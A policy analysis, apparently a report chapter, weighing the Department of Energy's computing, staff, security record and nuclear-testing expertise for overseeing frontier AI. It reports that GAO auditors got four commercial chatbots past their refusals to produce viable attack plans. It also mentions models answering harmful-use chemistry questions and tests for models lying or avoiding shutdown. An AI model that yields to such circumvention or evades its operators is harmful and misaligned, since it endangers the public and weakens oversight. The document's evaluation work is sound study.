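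Some tests need more computing power. An agent working for days on a software task has to keep rereading its earlier work, and testers sometimes retrain a model to see what it can do without its safeguards. But testers often don't need a large machine, because a company can let officials query a model on its own computers. This is partly why the Commerce center can test models on its small budget. Cloud companies also give away computing time. Burt (2026) reports in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* that Microsoft promised Genesis Mission researchers $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years.

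A tester needs its own machine when the questions or answers are secret, as they are in most serious tests of nuclear weapons knowledge. Lux is unsuitable for these tests because its security controls allow export-controlled data but not classified data. The laboratories have an advantage because they already have computers inside classified buildings, and these computers can be quite modest by AI standards.

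The Department's shortage of computing therefore matters most if it builds frontier models itself. With its present machines it could not keep up with the companies, and even with Solstice it would be well behind the largest of them. A secure host needs only a few nodes to run one copy of a model for a small group of officials. It would need far more to run the enormous numbers of agents that Generous and colleagues want for their AI factory. The Department would also face the same shortage as a model builder if the government ever wanted a company to train its next model inside a protected federal site.

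A regulator needs very little computing power, but a treaty verifier might need some, since one proposed check is to repeat a small part of a declared training run and compare the results. A machine performing 10^19 operations per second would take about 28 hours to repeat 1 percent of a 10^26-operation run.

So the second premise is true for testing, but only because testing needs so little computing. The Commerce center could buy or borrow enough for most unclassified tests, so the Department's very large machines give it little advantage in that work.

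### Private data centers on Department land

The Department also has land, some of it with power lines left over from the weapons program. In April 2025 it listed 16 sites where companies might build AI data centers, and in July it chose four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, the former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah in Kentucky, and Savannah River. Companies would pay for the buildings, the computers and probably new power plants. The Department hoped the first data centers would be operating by the end of 2027 and began asking for proposals in autumn 2025. None of the four sites seems to have a working data center yet.

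A fifth site, near Portsmouth, Ohio, may overtake them. SB Energy has been planning a 10-gigawatt campus at the Department's old enrichment site there, and OpenAI's lease seems to be for the same project. If so, one of the largest AI data centers in the world would be on Department land.

A company that leases land from the Department owns its machines and the model weights on them, and the Department would have no right to examine either unless the lease gave it one. The plan could help the country build data centers faster, and a site beside a guarded laboratory may be easier to protect from intruders, but the plan adds very little to the Department's ability to judge a model.

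### The people

The Senate bill's figure of more than 40,000 technical staff includes people in fields from particle physics to nuclear waste chemistry, so it is a poor guide to how many understand frontier AI. Those who run the supercomputers have relevant skills, because they keep single calculations going across thousands of chips, which is also a large part of training a frontier model. Oak Ridge opened Titan, the first supercomputer to use GPUs on a large scale, in 2012, and its Frontier supercomputer was the first to reach an exaflop, in 2022. But few of the laboratories' staff are likely to have trained a model at frontier scale, because until recently they had no suitable machine.

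Companies also pay far more. Fu conceded this to the Senate in 2024, and the difference has probably grown since. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. The maximum on the main federal pay scale is just under $200,000. That limit does not apply to laboratory staff, who work for contractors, but it does apply to most of the federal officials who would have to make any binding decision about a model.

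No public count seems to exist of how many AI specialists have left the laboratories for industry, so it is hard to tell whether the Department is losing them faster than it can hire. Its reliance on suppliers is better documented. NNSA describes Mission and Vision as joint designs with Nvidia and the computer maker HPE, and a further $20 million of Microsoft's pledge to the Genesis Mission pays for engineering and technical support.

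Pay matters less in staffing some kinds of testing. Judging whether a model's answer would help someone build a warhead requires a weapons designer, and AI companies have few jobs for weapons designers, so the laboratories can probably keep them. The laboratories will find it much harder to keep specialists who know how to get dangerous answers out of a model, and testing a model for nuclear risks requires both kinds of expert.

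## Protecting secrets: the Department's system and its failures

An agency that examines frontier models will hold secrets that other countries would like to steal. It may have a copy of an unreleased model's weights, and it will probably have notes on how to get dangerous answers out of the model. People who want the Department to lead think its laboratories are the safest place for such material, because they have guarded nuclear weapons information since the 1940s. The laboratories have a strict security system but also a long record of failures. The system's designers also had warheads in mind, which involve a different kind of secret from model weights.

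### How the system works

Officials classify most government secrets after deciding that their release would harm national security. Nuclear weapons information needs no such decision, so lawyers call it "born secret." Under the Atomic Energy Act, Restricted Data means all data about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, about producing plutonium or enriched uranium, and about using those materials to produce energy. It stays secret until the Department declassifies it. On the government's reading of the act, a university physicist who worked out a new warhead design would have created Restricted Data. The same reading might cover a design that an AI model worked out, though no court has ruled on this.

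Access to Restricted Data requires a clearance. The Department's higher clearance, Q, requires a background investigation as thorough as that for a Top Secret clearance elsewhere in the government, and it makes the holder eligible for Restricted Data at every level. The L clearance requires a lighter investigation. Its holders can see most kinds of classified information up to Secret, but Restricted Data only at the lowest level, Confidential.

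A clearance only makes a person eligible to see classified information. Someone responsible for the information must also decide that the person needs it for a particular job, a rule known as need-to-know. The Department puts its most sensitive weapons data into numbered categories called Sigmas, and a designer who has access to one does not automatically have access to the others. This limits how much any one insider could steal.

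Classified files stay on air-gapped computers, which have no connection to the internet. Encrypted links join the classified networks at different sites. Guards, locked rooms and rules about phones and portable drives are supposed to stop people from carrying data out. A reviewer has to check a file before anyone moves it to an ordinary machine.

Companies' secrets get weaker protection than classified information. A company that works with a laboratory usually signs an agreement that sets out what the staff must keep confidential, and data they produce together under a cooperative research agreement can be withheld from the public for up to five years. Staff label the files and share them only with people on the project, as Idaho does for the competing reactor developers it works with. But this material normally sits on the laboratory's unclassified network. A company can sue if its secrets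 leak, but that does not make them secret again.

### What would protect model weights

Much of the system exists because people can carry secrets in their heads. A designer who knows how a warhead's parts fit together can explain it to a foreign agent, so the Department looks into its employees' debts and foreign contacts. An AI model's weights can be a trillion numbers, too many to memorize, so a thief has to copy them, and the controls on copying matter most.

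At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone. The air gap and the bans on portable drives are therefore the most useful parts of the system for protecting weights. Operators can also limit how fast data leaves a machine. If a thousand people are reading a model's answers at once, each receiving 100 tokens a second at about four bytes per token, the machine needs to send only 400 kilobytes a second. At that limit, copying a terabyte out through the same connection would take 29 days, even if the machine sent no answers in the meantime.

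Need-to-know can also be much stricter for model weights than for weapons data. A weapons designer has to read design data to do the job, but a chemist can use a model and see only its answers. Hundreds of people could use a model while only a handful of administrators had access to its files.

Secrecy also has to last much longer for weapons than for model weights. A warhead design from the 1980s is still dangerous, but a thief would gain little from a frontier model of 2024, since better ones are free to download. A Q clearance can take many months, which is a long time compared with how long a model stays at the frontier.

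The most important limit is that a laboratory protects only its own copy of a model's weights. If a company also keeps the weights in its commercial data centers, a thief can steal them there, even if the laboratory's copy is behind an air gap. Each extra copy is also one more thing to guard. The laboratories' protection would therefore matter most for a model that existed nowhere else, such as one that the government built or one that a company trained inside a federal site.

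### Commercial models on classified machines

The laboratories have already tried hosting a company's model. On January 30, 2025, OpenAI announced that it and Microsoft would install an OpenAI reasoning model on Los Alamos's Venado supercomputer for researchers at the three weapons laboratories. In May 2025, OpenAI staff arrived with an armed escort, carrying the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases, according to *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, Joshua Keating's April 2026 Vox report from Los Alamos.

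The laboratory then moved Venado to a classified network. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), its uses there include studying how plutonium ages and checking safeguards against biological threats. Scientists query the model from their desktop computers. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at the laboratory, told Vox he was surprised by how fast people came to depend on it.

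The move cut off a number of unclassified research projects that had been using Venado, which is one reason the laboratory plans two machines, Mission for weapons research and Vision for more open science. The model was also aging. OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before the laboratory announced, on August 28, 2025, that o3 was running. Updating a model behind an air gap means bringing in new files under guard, so its users are likely to have somewhat older models than the public has.

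The project shows that a company will hand over its weights when it trusts the arrangements. It is weaker evidence that companies would trust the laboratories with their most valuable secrets, such as the weights of an unreleased model, because OpenAI had released o3 to the public in April 2025, before the briefcases arrived.

In June 2026, NNSA, working with Amazon Web Services, opened a cloud computing service for Secret Restricted Data. According to NNSA (2026), it is the first cloud authorized to process such data across the whole nuclear weapons enterprise, and it will run NNSA's first work for the Genesis Mission. Staff at laboratories and factories in different states will be able to use the same tools. NNSA promises to keep boundaries between users, which it will need because a shared system can give one dishonest employee access to files from more than one site.

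Companies also compete with the weapons laboratories to host AI for classified work. Microsoft put GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for American intelligence agencies in 2024, before OpenAI's model reached Los Alamos. In July 2026, CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, and the defense contractor Leidos announced a similar service for intelligence and defense agencies. They will run it in data centers that meet the government's standard for handling intelligence secrets, according to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026).

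### The CSIS analysis

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organization, accepts that these partnerships can strengthen defense research but is mainly concerned that they create more places to attack. The weapons networks are closed, though not immune to attack. Companies and laboratories work together on many unclassified systems around these networks, including research computers and cloud services. A spy who broke into one of these systems to steal a company's AI methods might also learn something about nuclear work.

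If hackers who wanted only commercial secrets broke into a system near the weapons program, American officials might mistake the break-in for reconnaissance of the nuclear arsenal and respond far more harshly. CSIS thinks this could deter some attackers, but it also raises the danger of escalation when others go ahead. This seems to be a real drawback of keeping commercial and weapons secrets together, one that a Commerce Department center would mostly avoid.

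As the laboratories become harder to break into, attackers have more reason to try their partners. CSIS gives the example of Silk Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that has used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to reach its targets' data. CSIS proposes several measures that would help whichever agency led on frontier AI security. It wants Congress to renew the 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats, and the government to treat frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure. For the American Science Cloud, a planned system for sharing laboratory data with industry and universities, it recommends strict identity checks and keeping the most sensitive data at the laboratories.

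### One model trained on many secrets

Divyansh Kaushik, then at the Federation of American Scientists, warned of a different danger in a statement to the Senate energy committee, *Recent Advances in Artificial Intelligence and the Department of Energy's Role* (2023). He supported the Department's plan to build AI models, including classified ones, but said that a frontier model trained on classified data could give adversaries "a single point of attack". He repeated the warning when the Department launched the program in 2024, according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*.

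Need-to-know keeps secrets in separate compartments, but training mixes everything a model reads into one set of weights. Models can memorize parts of their training data and repeat them when prompted in the right way. A person with access to one compartment might therefore be able to question the model about the others, and a thief who copied the weights could question it for as long as they liked without being monitored.

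Builders can reduce the risk by training a separate model for each compartment, although each would learn from less data. They can also keep the secrets out of the weights by using an ordinary model that retrieves documents as needed, with access only to the files the user is allowed to see. This is safer but probably loses some of the benefit, since the model never learns from the whole collection.

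At Los Alamos, according to Vox, data from the country's more than 1,000 nuclear tests is now used to train AI that helps maintain the arsenal. It is unclear whether anyone has retrained OpenAI's own model on this data. The laboratory keeps some of its most sensitive nuclear data on magnetic tapes, away from any accessible network, which limits what a thief or a prying user could reach through a chatbot.

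### Insiders and missing files

Los Alamos has had a case that closely resembles the theft of model weights. In 1999 investigators suspected that China had obtained design information about the W88, a modern submarine warhead, and focused on Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist who worked on weapons simulation codes. The laboratory fired him in March. The government never charged him with espionage, but investigators found that he had copied simulation codes and weapons data from the classified network to an unclassified one, and from there to portable tapes. According to the indictment, the total was 806 megabytes, less than a thousandth the size of a model with a trillion weights.

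Lee spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one of 59 counts, and the judge apologized for how the government had treated him. Seven of the tapes were never found, and Lee said he had thrown them away. The system failed because one person, whose clearance and need-to-know were in order, could move files from the classified network to the unclassified one without anyone stopping him.

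In June 1999 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, chaired by former senator Warren Rudman, published *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*. The report praised the laboratories' research but called the Department a dysfunctional bureaucracy that could not reform itself, and it recommended a more independent agency to run the weapons program. Congress created NNSA that autumn, and it opened in March 2000.

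Weeks later, in May 2000, as a wildfire approached Los Alamos, staff went to a vault to secure two hard drives and found them missing. The drives held details of American and foreign weapons for use by the team that would disarm a terrorist's bomb. The laboratory took more than three weeks to tell the Department. In June the drives turned up behind a photocopier, in an area that searchers had already checked. Prosecutors brought no charges, and nobody publicly explained how the drives got there.

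In October 2006 police on a drug call at a trailer in Los Alamos found classified documents and a portable drive that a former contract worker had taken home. The Secretary of Energy forced out the head of NNSA a few months later. The Department also proposed fines of $3.3 million against the laboratory's past and present operators, using its legal power, described by FindLaw, to penalize contractors for security violations.

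Other failures involved who had access to secret work. *Labs' sloppy security for classified tech* (2004) cites a 2004 inspector general's report that found foreign nationals working on secret research programs at the laboratories despite a ban. From at least January 2018 to December 2022, a federal employee under formal inquiry had unescorted access to a subcontractor's site that did classified nuclear weapons work, according to Defense Daily.

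### The Y-12 break-in

Y-12, in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, is an NNSA factory, not one of the 17 laboratories. It stores the country's main stock of highly enriched uranium. Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences and reached the outer wall of the storage building, where they painted slogans and splashed blood. Guards were slow to respond because false alarms were common and some cameras had been broken for months.

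The company that supplied the guards lost its contract. A jury convicted the activists of sabotage, but an appeals court overturned that conviction in 2015. The activists never got inside the building, and a thief would have needed much more than bolt cutters to remove any uranium. But when people call the Department a safe place, they are usually thinking of its guards and fences, and three unarmed amateurs got past several layers of them.

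### Network intrusions

Hackers have repeatedly entered the Department's unclassified networks. In December 2020 the Department found that it had installed a tampered update of SolarWinds Orion, a network management program used by thousands of organizations. Russian intelligence officers had hidden a back door in the update. The Department said the malware had reached only its business networks, including some at NNSA, and not its weapons systems.

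In 2023 hackers took the personal data of about 45,000 people from a human resources system at Idaho National Laboratory. CS Hub's *Data breach at US nuclear energy firm leaks sensitive employee information* notes that reports at the time did not suggest the hackers had taken any nuclear secrets. But a list of a nuclear laboratory's employees, with their addresses and bank details, would help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to approach.

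In July 2025 attackers used a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into many organizations, including NNSA. The 2020 breach had also come through a supplier's product. Microsoft attributed the first SharePoint attacks to Chinese groups. The Department said that only a very small number of its systems had been affected and that it knew of no loss of classified information.

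In *Nuclear agency's top IT official*, Wilkinson (2026) reports that NNSA's technology chief, James Wolff, asked at a September 2026 conference why suppliers did not tell NNSA about a breach "until it's in the news". Wolff also said that a small outside firm had recently found an "incredible risk" in one of NNSA's system providers that other checks had missed. NNSA is dropping the provider. Its new classified cloud and AI models also come from outside companies, so weaknesses in suppliers' security will probably matter more in future.

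### Recent lapses with classified material

No theft of weapons data seems to have become public in 2026, but the Department's enforcement office has continued to open security investigations. In July it told the contractor at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, that it would investigate the improper protection of a classified desktop computer, according to the Department of Energy's *Notice of Intent to Investigate, PanTeXas Deterrence, LLC* (2026). The previous September it had opened an inquiry into an NNSA site in Santa Barbara, California, where staff had processed classified information on unapproved systems. Other cases since 2023 involve people bringing forbidden devices into secure areas at all three weapons laboratories. Most of these lapses were probably careless and harmless, but they were lapses in the controls on copying, which would also protect model weights.

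The Department has also had trouble controlling who has access. In April 2025 NPR reported that two members of DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, had accounts on classified networks for nuclear weapons information (KPBS, 2025). A Department spokesperson called the report false, then confirmed later that day that the accounts existed but said nobody had ever activated them. In November 2025 NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, wrote to staff and laboratory directors that past actions by people connected with NNSA had "undermined national leadership's confidence" in the agency's ability to protect information, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). He did not say what those actions were.

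Auditors have found weaknesses in how the Department manages security. In December 2025 its inspector general reported that it had no department-wide framework for governing AI and cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk. A May 2026 audit, most of which is not public, identified eight areas for improvement. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that NNSA had cut back its oversight of nuclear material security after losing staff (Newhouse 2026, *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*). A new AI role would need the same kind of federal supervisors.

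### How AI companies compare

Supporters of the Department can reply that leaving security to private companies is worse. These companies now hold nearly all frontier model weights, are under commercial pressure to move fast, and have no comparable experience of guarding secrets from foreign intelligence services.

The most detailed public study is still the RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues. They listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security. Level 1 can stop amateurs, level 3 can stop criminal gangs and many insiders, and level 5 could withstand the most determined efforts of the most capable states. They judged that no developer could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would take years and help from national security agencies. They did not rate individual companies. For the higher levels they recommended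 isolated networks and very tight limits on access, which the weapons laboratories have used for decades.

In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stricter security for its strongest model, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. It said these measures did not cover sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. Companies have had insider cases too. In March 2024 prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computers to a personal account. He had access to the files for his job, much as Lee did.

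The Department's security record is hard to compare with that of the AI companies because outsiders see much more of it. Inspectors general, congressional auditors and an enforcement office all look for the Department's failures and publish many of them. Companies have fewer obligations to disclose theirs. A hacker stole details of OpenAI's technology from an internal forum in early 2023, and the public learned of it only when the New York Times reported it in July 2024. The Department's list of failures also covers more than 25 years and dozens of sites, whereas the leading AI companies have had valuable model weights for only a few years.

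A classified laboratory machine is probably harder to steal from over a network than a company's data center, because it isn't connected to the internet and doesn't have to serve millions of customers. The known intrusions at NNSA reached unclassified systems, and SecurityWeek's *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (2026) describes the same pattern in an attack on the Air Force in November. The Department's advantage against dishonest employees is much less clear, since its worst cases involved people who already had access.

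If a company lent its model weights to a laboratory for testing, they would be fairly safe on a classified machine and much less safe on an ordinary laboratory network. Any lead agency could require a classified machine, and for most tests it could rent one from a private supplier. But tests that use nuclear weapons data would have to run on systems that meet the rules for Restricted Data, and the Department writes most of those rules.

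## Testing AI models for nuclear and other weapons risks

The argument's fourth premise is that judging whether a model could help someone make weapons requires weapons expertise, which the Department has. This is clearly true of nuclear weapons. But a model might also help someone make a homemade bomb, a biological weapon or malicious software, and knowing how a warhead works helps little in judging those risks.

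### Why nuclear tests need cleared staff

If a chatbot describes how to shape a warhead component, the description could be accurate, or it could contain a mistake that would delay a bomb maker by years. A physicist without a clearance could check it against published science but would not know what weapons designers actually do. A tester who does know almost certainly learned it through access to Restricted Data.

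After a test, the company will want to know which of its model's answers were correct, but the tester cannot tell it, because that would confirm secrets to everyone who read the report. For the same reason, the Department tells its cleared staff not to comment on published claims about weapon design, even false ones. If they denied only the false claims, people could work out the true ones from their silence.

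Even a test score can reveal which answers are correct. If a tester asked a model ten yes-or-no questions and the company recorded the model's answers, a score of ten would show that every answer was right. A score of zero would show that every answer was wrong, so the company could reverse them all to get the right ones. A score of five would leave 252 possible sets of correct answers, but scores for later versions of the model on the same questions would narrow them down. Testers can limit what they reveal by keeping the questions secret and reporting only a general level of concern, though this gives the company less information. Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 safety report for the Claude 4 models that NNSA shares only high-level metrics and guidance with it.

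Design secrets may matter less than this caution suggests. In the Nth Country Experiment, which began in 1964, Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources. Within three years they had a design that the laboratory's experts judged workable. A bomb maker's harder problem is getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a chatbot cannot supply. The Department is therefore best qualified to test for a danger that AI may increase less than some others, at least from terrorists. A country that already had the material would gain more from design advice.

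### NNSA's work with Anthropic

The best-documented nuclear testing of a commercial model began in April 2024, when NNSA experts started red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret computing environment. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in such an environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot was due to run until February 2025 so that NNSA could also test Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models were already on the market, so the tests could improve later safeguards but not delay a release.

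After a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began building a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones as they happen, much as a spam filter sorts email. According to Anthropic, NNSA drew up a list of indicators that help distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see, and they used it to build the classifier.

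NNSA and Anthropic needed correctly labeled conversations to test the classifier. Because NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some benign. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the scores against the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

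### What the accuracy figures mean

In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2 percent of all the prompts correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts.

Those percentages imply that about 73 percent of the prompts were concerning, which leaves roughly 80 benign ones. The absence of false alarms among them is encouraging, but at 95 percent confidence the true rate could still be nearly 4 percent. Anthropic would need about 3,000 benign prompts without a false alarm to show that the rate was below 0.1 percent.

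The false-alarm rate matters because dangerous conversations are presumably very rare. Suppose, for illustration, that ten in a million conversations are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It would raise about ten true alerts and a thousand false ones, so about 99 percent of its alerts would be wrong. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take about 84 hours. With a false-alarm rate of 4 percent, there would be 40,000 false alerts, which would take more than 3,300 hours to review.

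A second check can reduce false alerts to a manageable number. When events in the Middle East increased interest in nuclear weapons, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about the news. Another Anthropic system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, used the added context to correctly identify them as harmless. If a second check in the illustrative case removed 99 percent of the false alerts and kept all the true ones, the reviewer would have about 20 alerts to read, and half would be real.

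Anthropic reports that the classifier has performed well on real conversations. It caught test prompts from the company's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. But Anthropic has given no detection rate for real traffic and would struggle to calculate one, because nobody knows how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, the company was running it experimentally on a percentage of Claude's traffic. Anthropic promised to share the method with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI companies, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily use the tool. No other company seems to have said publicly that it uses the classifier. Anthropic later listed the classifier among its past projects with the Department, and it is unclear how much of Claude's traffic it now covers.

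In this project the Department supplied knowledge that Anthropic could not have found elsewhere, while Anthropic decided which conversations to scan and what to do about the alerts. The arrangement depended on the company's goodwill, and Anthropic's relations with the government have since worsened. The Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop contract terms that barred using its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. It is not publicly known whether the dispute has affected NNSA's testing.

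### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

For about 19 months, the Department had a presidential instruction to lead on testing AI models for nuclear risks. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), which President Biden issued on October 24, 2024, kept the Department in the lead role on nuclear risk that its agreement with Commerce had already given it. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* reported that NNSA also had to seek to develop, within 120 days, a capability for "rapid systematic testing" of whether models could create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. The Department also had to send the President an annual report on those risks, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

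The 120 days ran out on February 21, 2025, a month after President Trump took office. Neither NNSA nor the White House seems to have said publicly whether the capability was ready by then. From November 2024, the Commerce center chaired the task force on national security testing, which was supposed to carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming, with the Department supplying nuclear expertise. The task force does not appear to have published any results.

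President Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The Secretary of Energy's tasks under the new memorandum include helping to plan secure computing facilities and forming partnerships with willing companies to protect their models, which may include joint red-teaming exercises. The public text does not mention testing models for nuclear risks, but a classified annex, due by September 3, might assign that task to the Department. NNSA can presumably continue the work without a presidential instruction, and the Department's agreement with Commerce was separate from the 2024 memorandum.

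The new memorandum does require the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence to propose standard methods for testing the AI systems that national security agencies use. These tests are meant to establish whether a system is reliable and stays under its operators' control, so a model could pass them and still help a member of the public build a weapon.

### What GAO's auditors did without a weapons laboratory

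In the spring of 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) ran its own test of commercial chatbots at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. The auditors consulted experts and chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two of the four most-used platforms (Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok) to each scenario without telling the companies.

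All four AI platforms that GAO tested produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours, according to *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). Two of the plans used vehicle bombs, and the other two were for attacks on substations, one with a drone and one with firearms. All four platforms suggested specific targets. The auditors' prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, such as refusals or a suspended account, but the auditors got around them each time with common techniques.

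GAO consulted the commander of a big-city fire department's bomb squad to check the bomb plans, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reported that, according to GAO's Kevin Walsh, experts had confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect. Many people can judge a plan for an ordinary bomb, but a bomb squad commander could not have judged a warhead design if GAO had asked for one.

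GAO tried each platform only once and had no comparison group of people planning the same attacks with just a search engine. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO's summary acknowledged that the information was not new and that the platforms had assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. So the test is strong evidence that a determined user could get past the safeguards, but much weaker evidence of how much the chatbots would help a real attacker.

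The companies replied that their products had improved since the spring, and Anthropic objected to how GAO had compared the models. One company reviewed more than 300 of the auditors' prompts and counted about a third as refused and another third as redirected to something less harmful. Walsh answered that the auditors still got what they were looking for.

The Department has some claim to handling the grid scenario because it is the federal agency responsible for the energy sector's security. But engineers at power companies also know which substations matter, so a lead agency could get this expertise from several sources.

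### Biology and chemistry

Much of the information needed to make a biological weapon is in published papers, but growing and handling microbes takes practical skill. A good test therefore compares how well people do laboratory work with and without the model's help, rather than only grading the model's answers. The difference in their performance is called uplift.

OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a study of this kind in July 2024. Experts and novices were to carry out safe, standard tasks, such as growing cells and inserting genetic material into them, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model that could respond to speech and images. OpenAI and Los Alamos do not seem to have published the results. There are also few public results from biological testing at the Department's other laboratories, such as Livermore and Pacific Northwest.

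Testers need security clearances for some of this work, such as comparing a model's suggestions with what intelligence agencies know about foreign weapons programs. The 2024 memorandum gave the Department, Homeland Security and the Commerce center 210 days to write a plan for classified biological tests. According to the Center for Health Security (2024), the plan had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for the development of biological weapons, which an international treaty bans.

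The Department was one of several agencies involved in this work. Lawfare reported that the memorandum made Homeland Security responsible for testing models for chemical and biological threats. A university with a suitable laboratory could also run an uplift study with harmless microbes without anyone needing a security clearance.

Commerce has gone further in chemistry without the Department in the lead. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a test it developed with the Commerce center. Experts chose its 600 questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions cover subjects such as how to synthesize a molecule, where the same method could make something useful or harmful. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly, and the best got about 67 percent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes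 first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

The models often recognized that a question could have a harmful use but answered it anyway. They were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, which surprised the researchers. DualChem measures knowledge and willingness to answer, so a high score does not mean that a model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Judging whether it could is harder, and chemical weapons experts, some of whom work at the laboratories, would be useful for that.

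### Cyberattacks

Testers can see whether a cyberattack works by running it against a practice machine, which takes no security clearance. Classified knowledge matters more for the most advanced attacks, because intelligence agencies know of software flaws that the public does not. This helps explain why the White House gave the classified cyber benchmark to the NSA.

Many attackers who use AI are not very sophisticated. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a February 2026 case in which a low-skilled attacker used stolen passwords and several commercial AI services to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. An ordinary security engineer could judge whether a model would help with an attack like that. The Department has good cybersecurity researchers, including at Sandia, but so do many companies and several other agencies.

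Oak Ridge works on the related problem of attacks on AI systems themselves, such as subtly altering an image so that a model misreads it. The laboratory's Center for AI Security Research uses a tool called Lantern to evaluate such attacks, and was preparing another, Photon, to examine large numbers of models. In GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*, the center's director, Edmon Begoli, said that such assessments take people many months, so the center wants to speed them up with the laboratory's high-performance computers.

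The center works with Homeland Security, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, to spread these tools across the government. This work could be useful to whichever agency leads on frontier AI, and Oak Ridge can supply it to that agency. It requires expertise in AI and computing, with no obvious need for knowledge of weapons.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. To look for early signs, testers might give a model a job in a simulated office and watch whether it lies about its work or tries to avoid being shut down. They have to build convincing simulations and notice when the model has recognized that it is in one. Most people with these skills work at AI companies and specialist institutes. The tests also don't require classified information. In 2024 the White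 House assigned the Commerce Department to test "system autonomy", which partly overlaps with loss of control.

The best argument that weapons expertise carries over to AI is the laboratories' experience with safety engineering. Sandia's engineers design warheads so that they will not explode by accident or without authorization. The weapons laboratories have also assessed the stockpile without nuclear test explosions since 1992, so they have long experience deciding whether to trust something dangerous that they cannot fully test. However, they rely on well-understood physics and data from past explosions, and nobody has a comparable theory of what a frontier model will do.

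For this danger, the laboratories' isolated computers may be more useful than their weapons designers. Specialists from another agency or a company could run their experiments on a disconnected machine like the one Generous and colleagues proposed.

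## Applying nuclear arms control verification to AI agreements

The argument's fifth premise is that any international agreement on AI would need verification, meaning the inspections, measurements and records that let each party check on the others. If countries negotiate such an agreement, supporters of the Department can point out that its laboratories have been building equipment to check nuclear agreements for more than 60 years. Most of the evidence on how verification works also comes from nuclear agreements. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen international nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones in the rest of arms control since the Second World War, covering chemical weapons and conventional forces in Europe.

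Verification is difficult partly because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating usually also see things the host has good reason to hide. This problem was handled differently in each of the nuclear cases.

### Detecting nuclear tests from space

In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, each relying on the others' word. American officials worried that a country could continue testing in space. An explosion there gives off nearly all its energy as X-rays, which cannot reach detectors on the ground through the atmosphere. In 1959 Los Alamos and Sandia formed a committee to study whether satellites could detect such tests.

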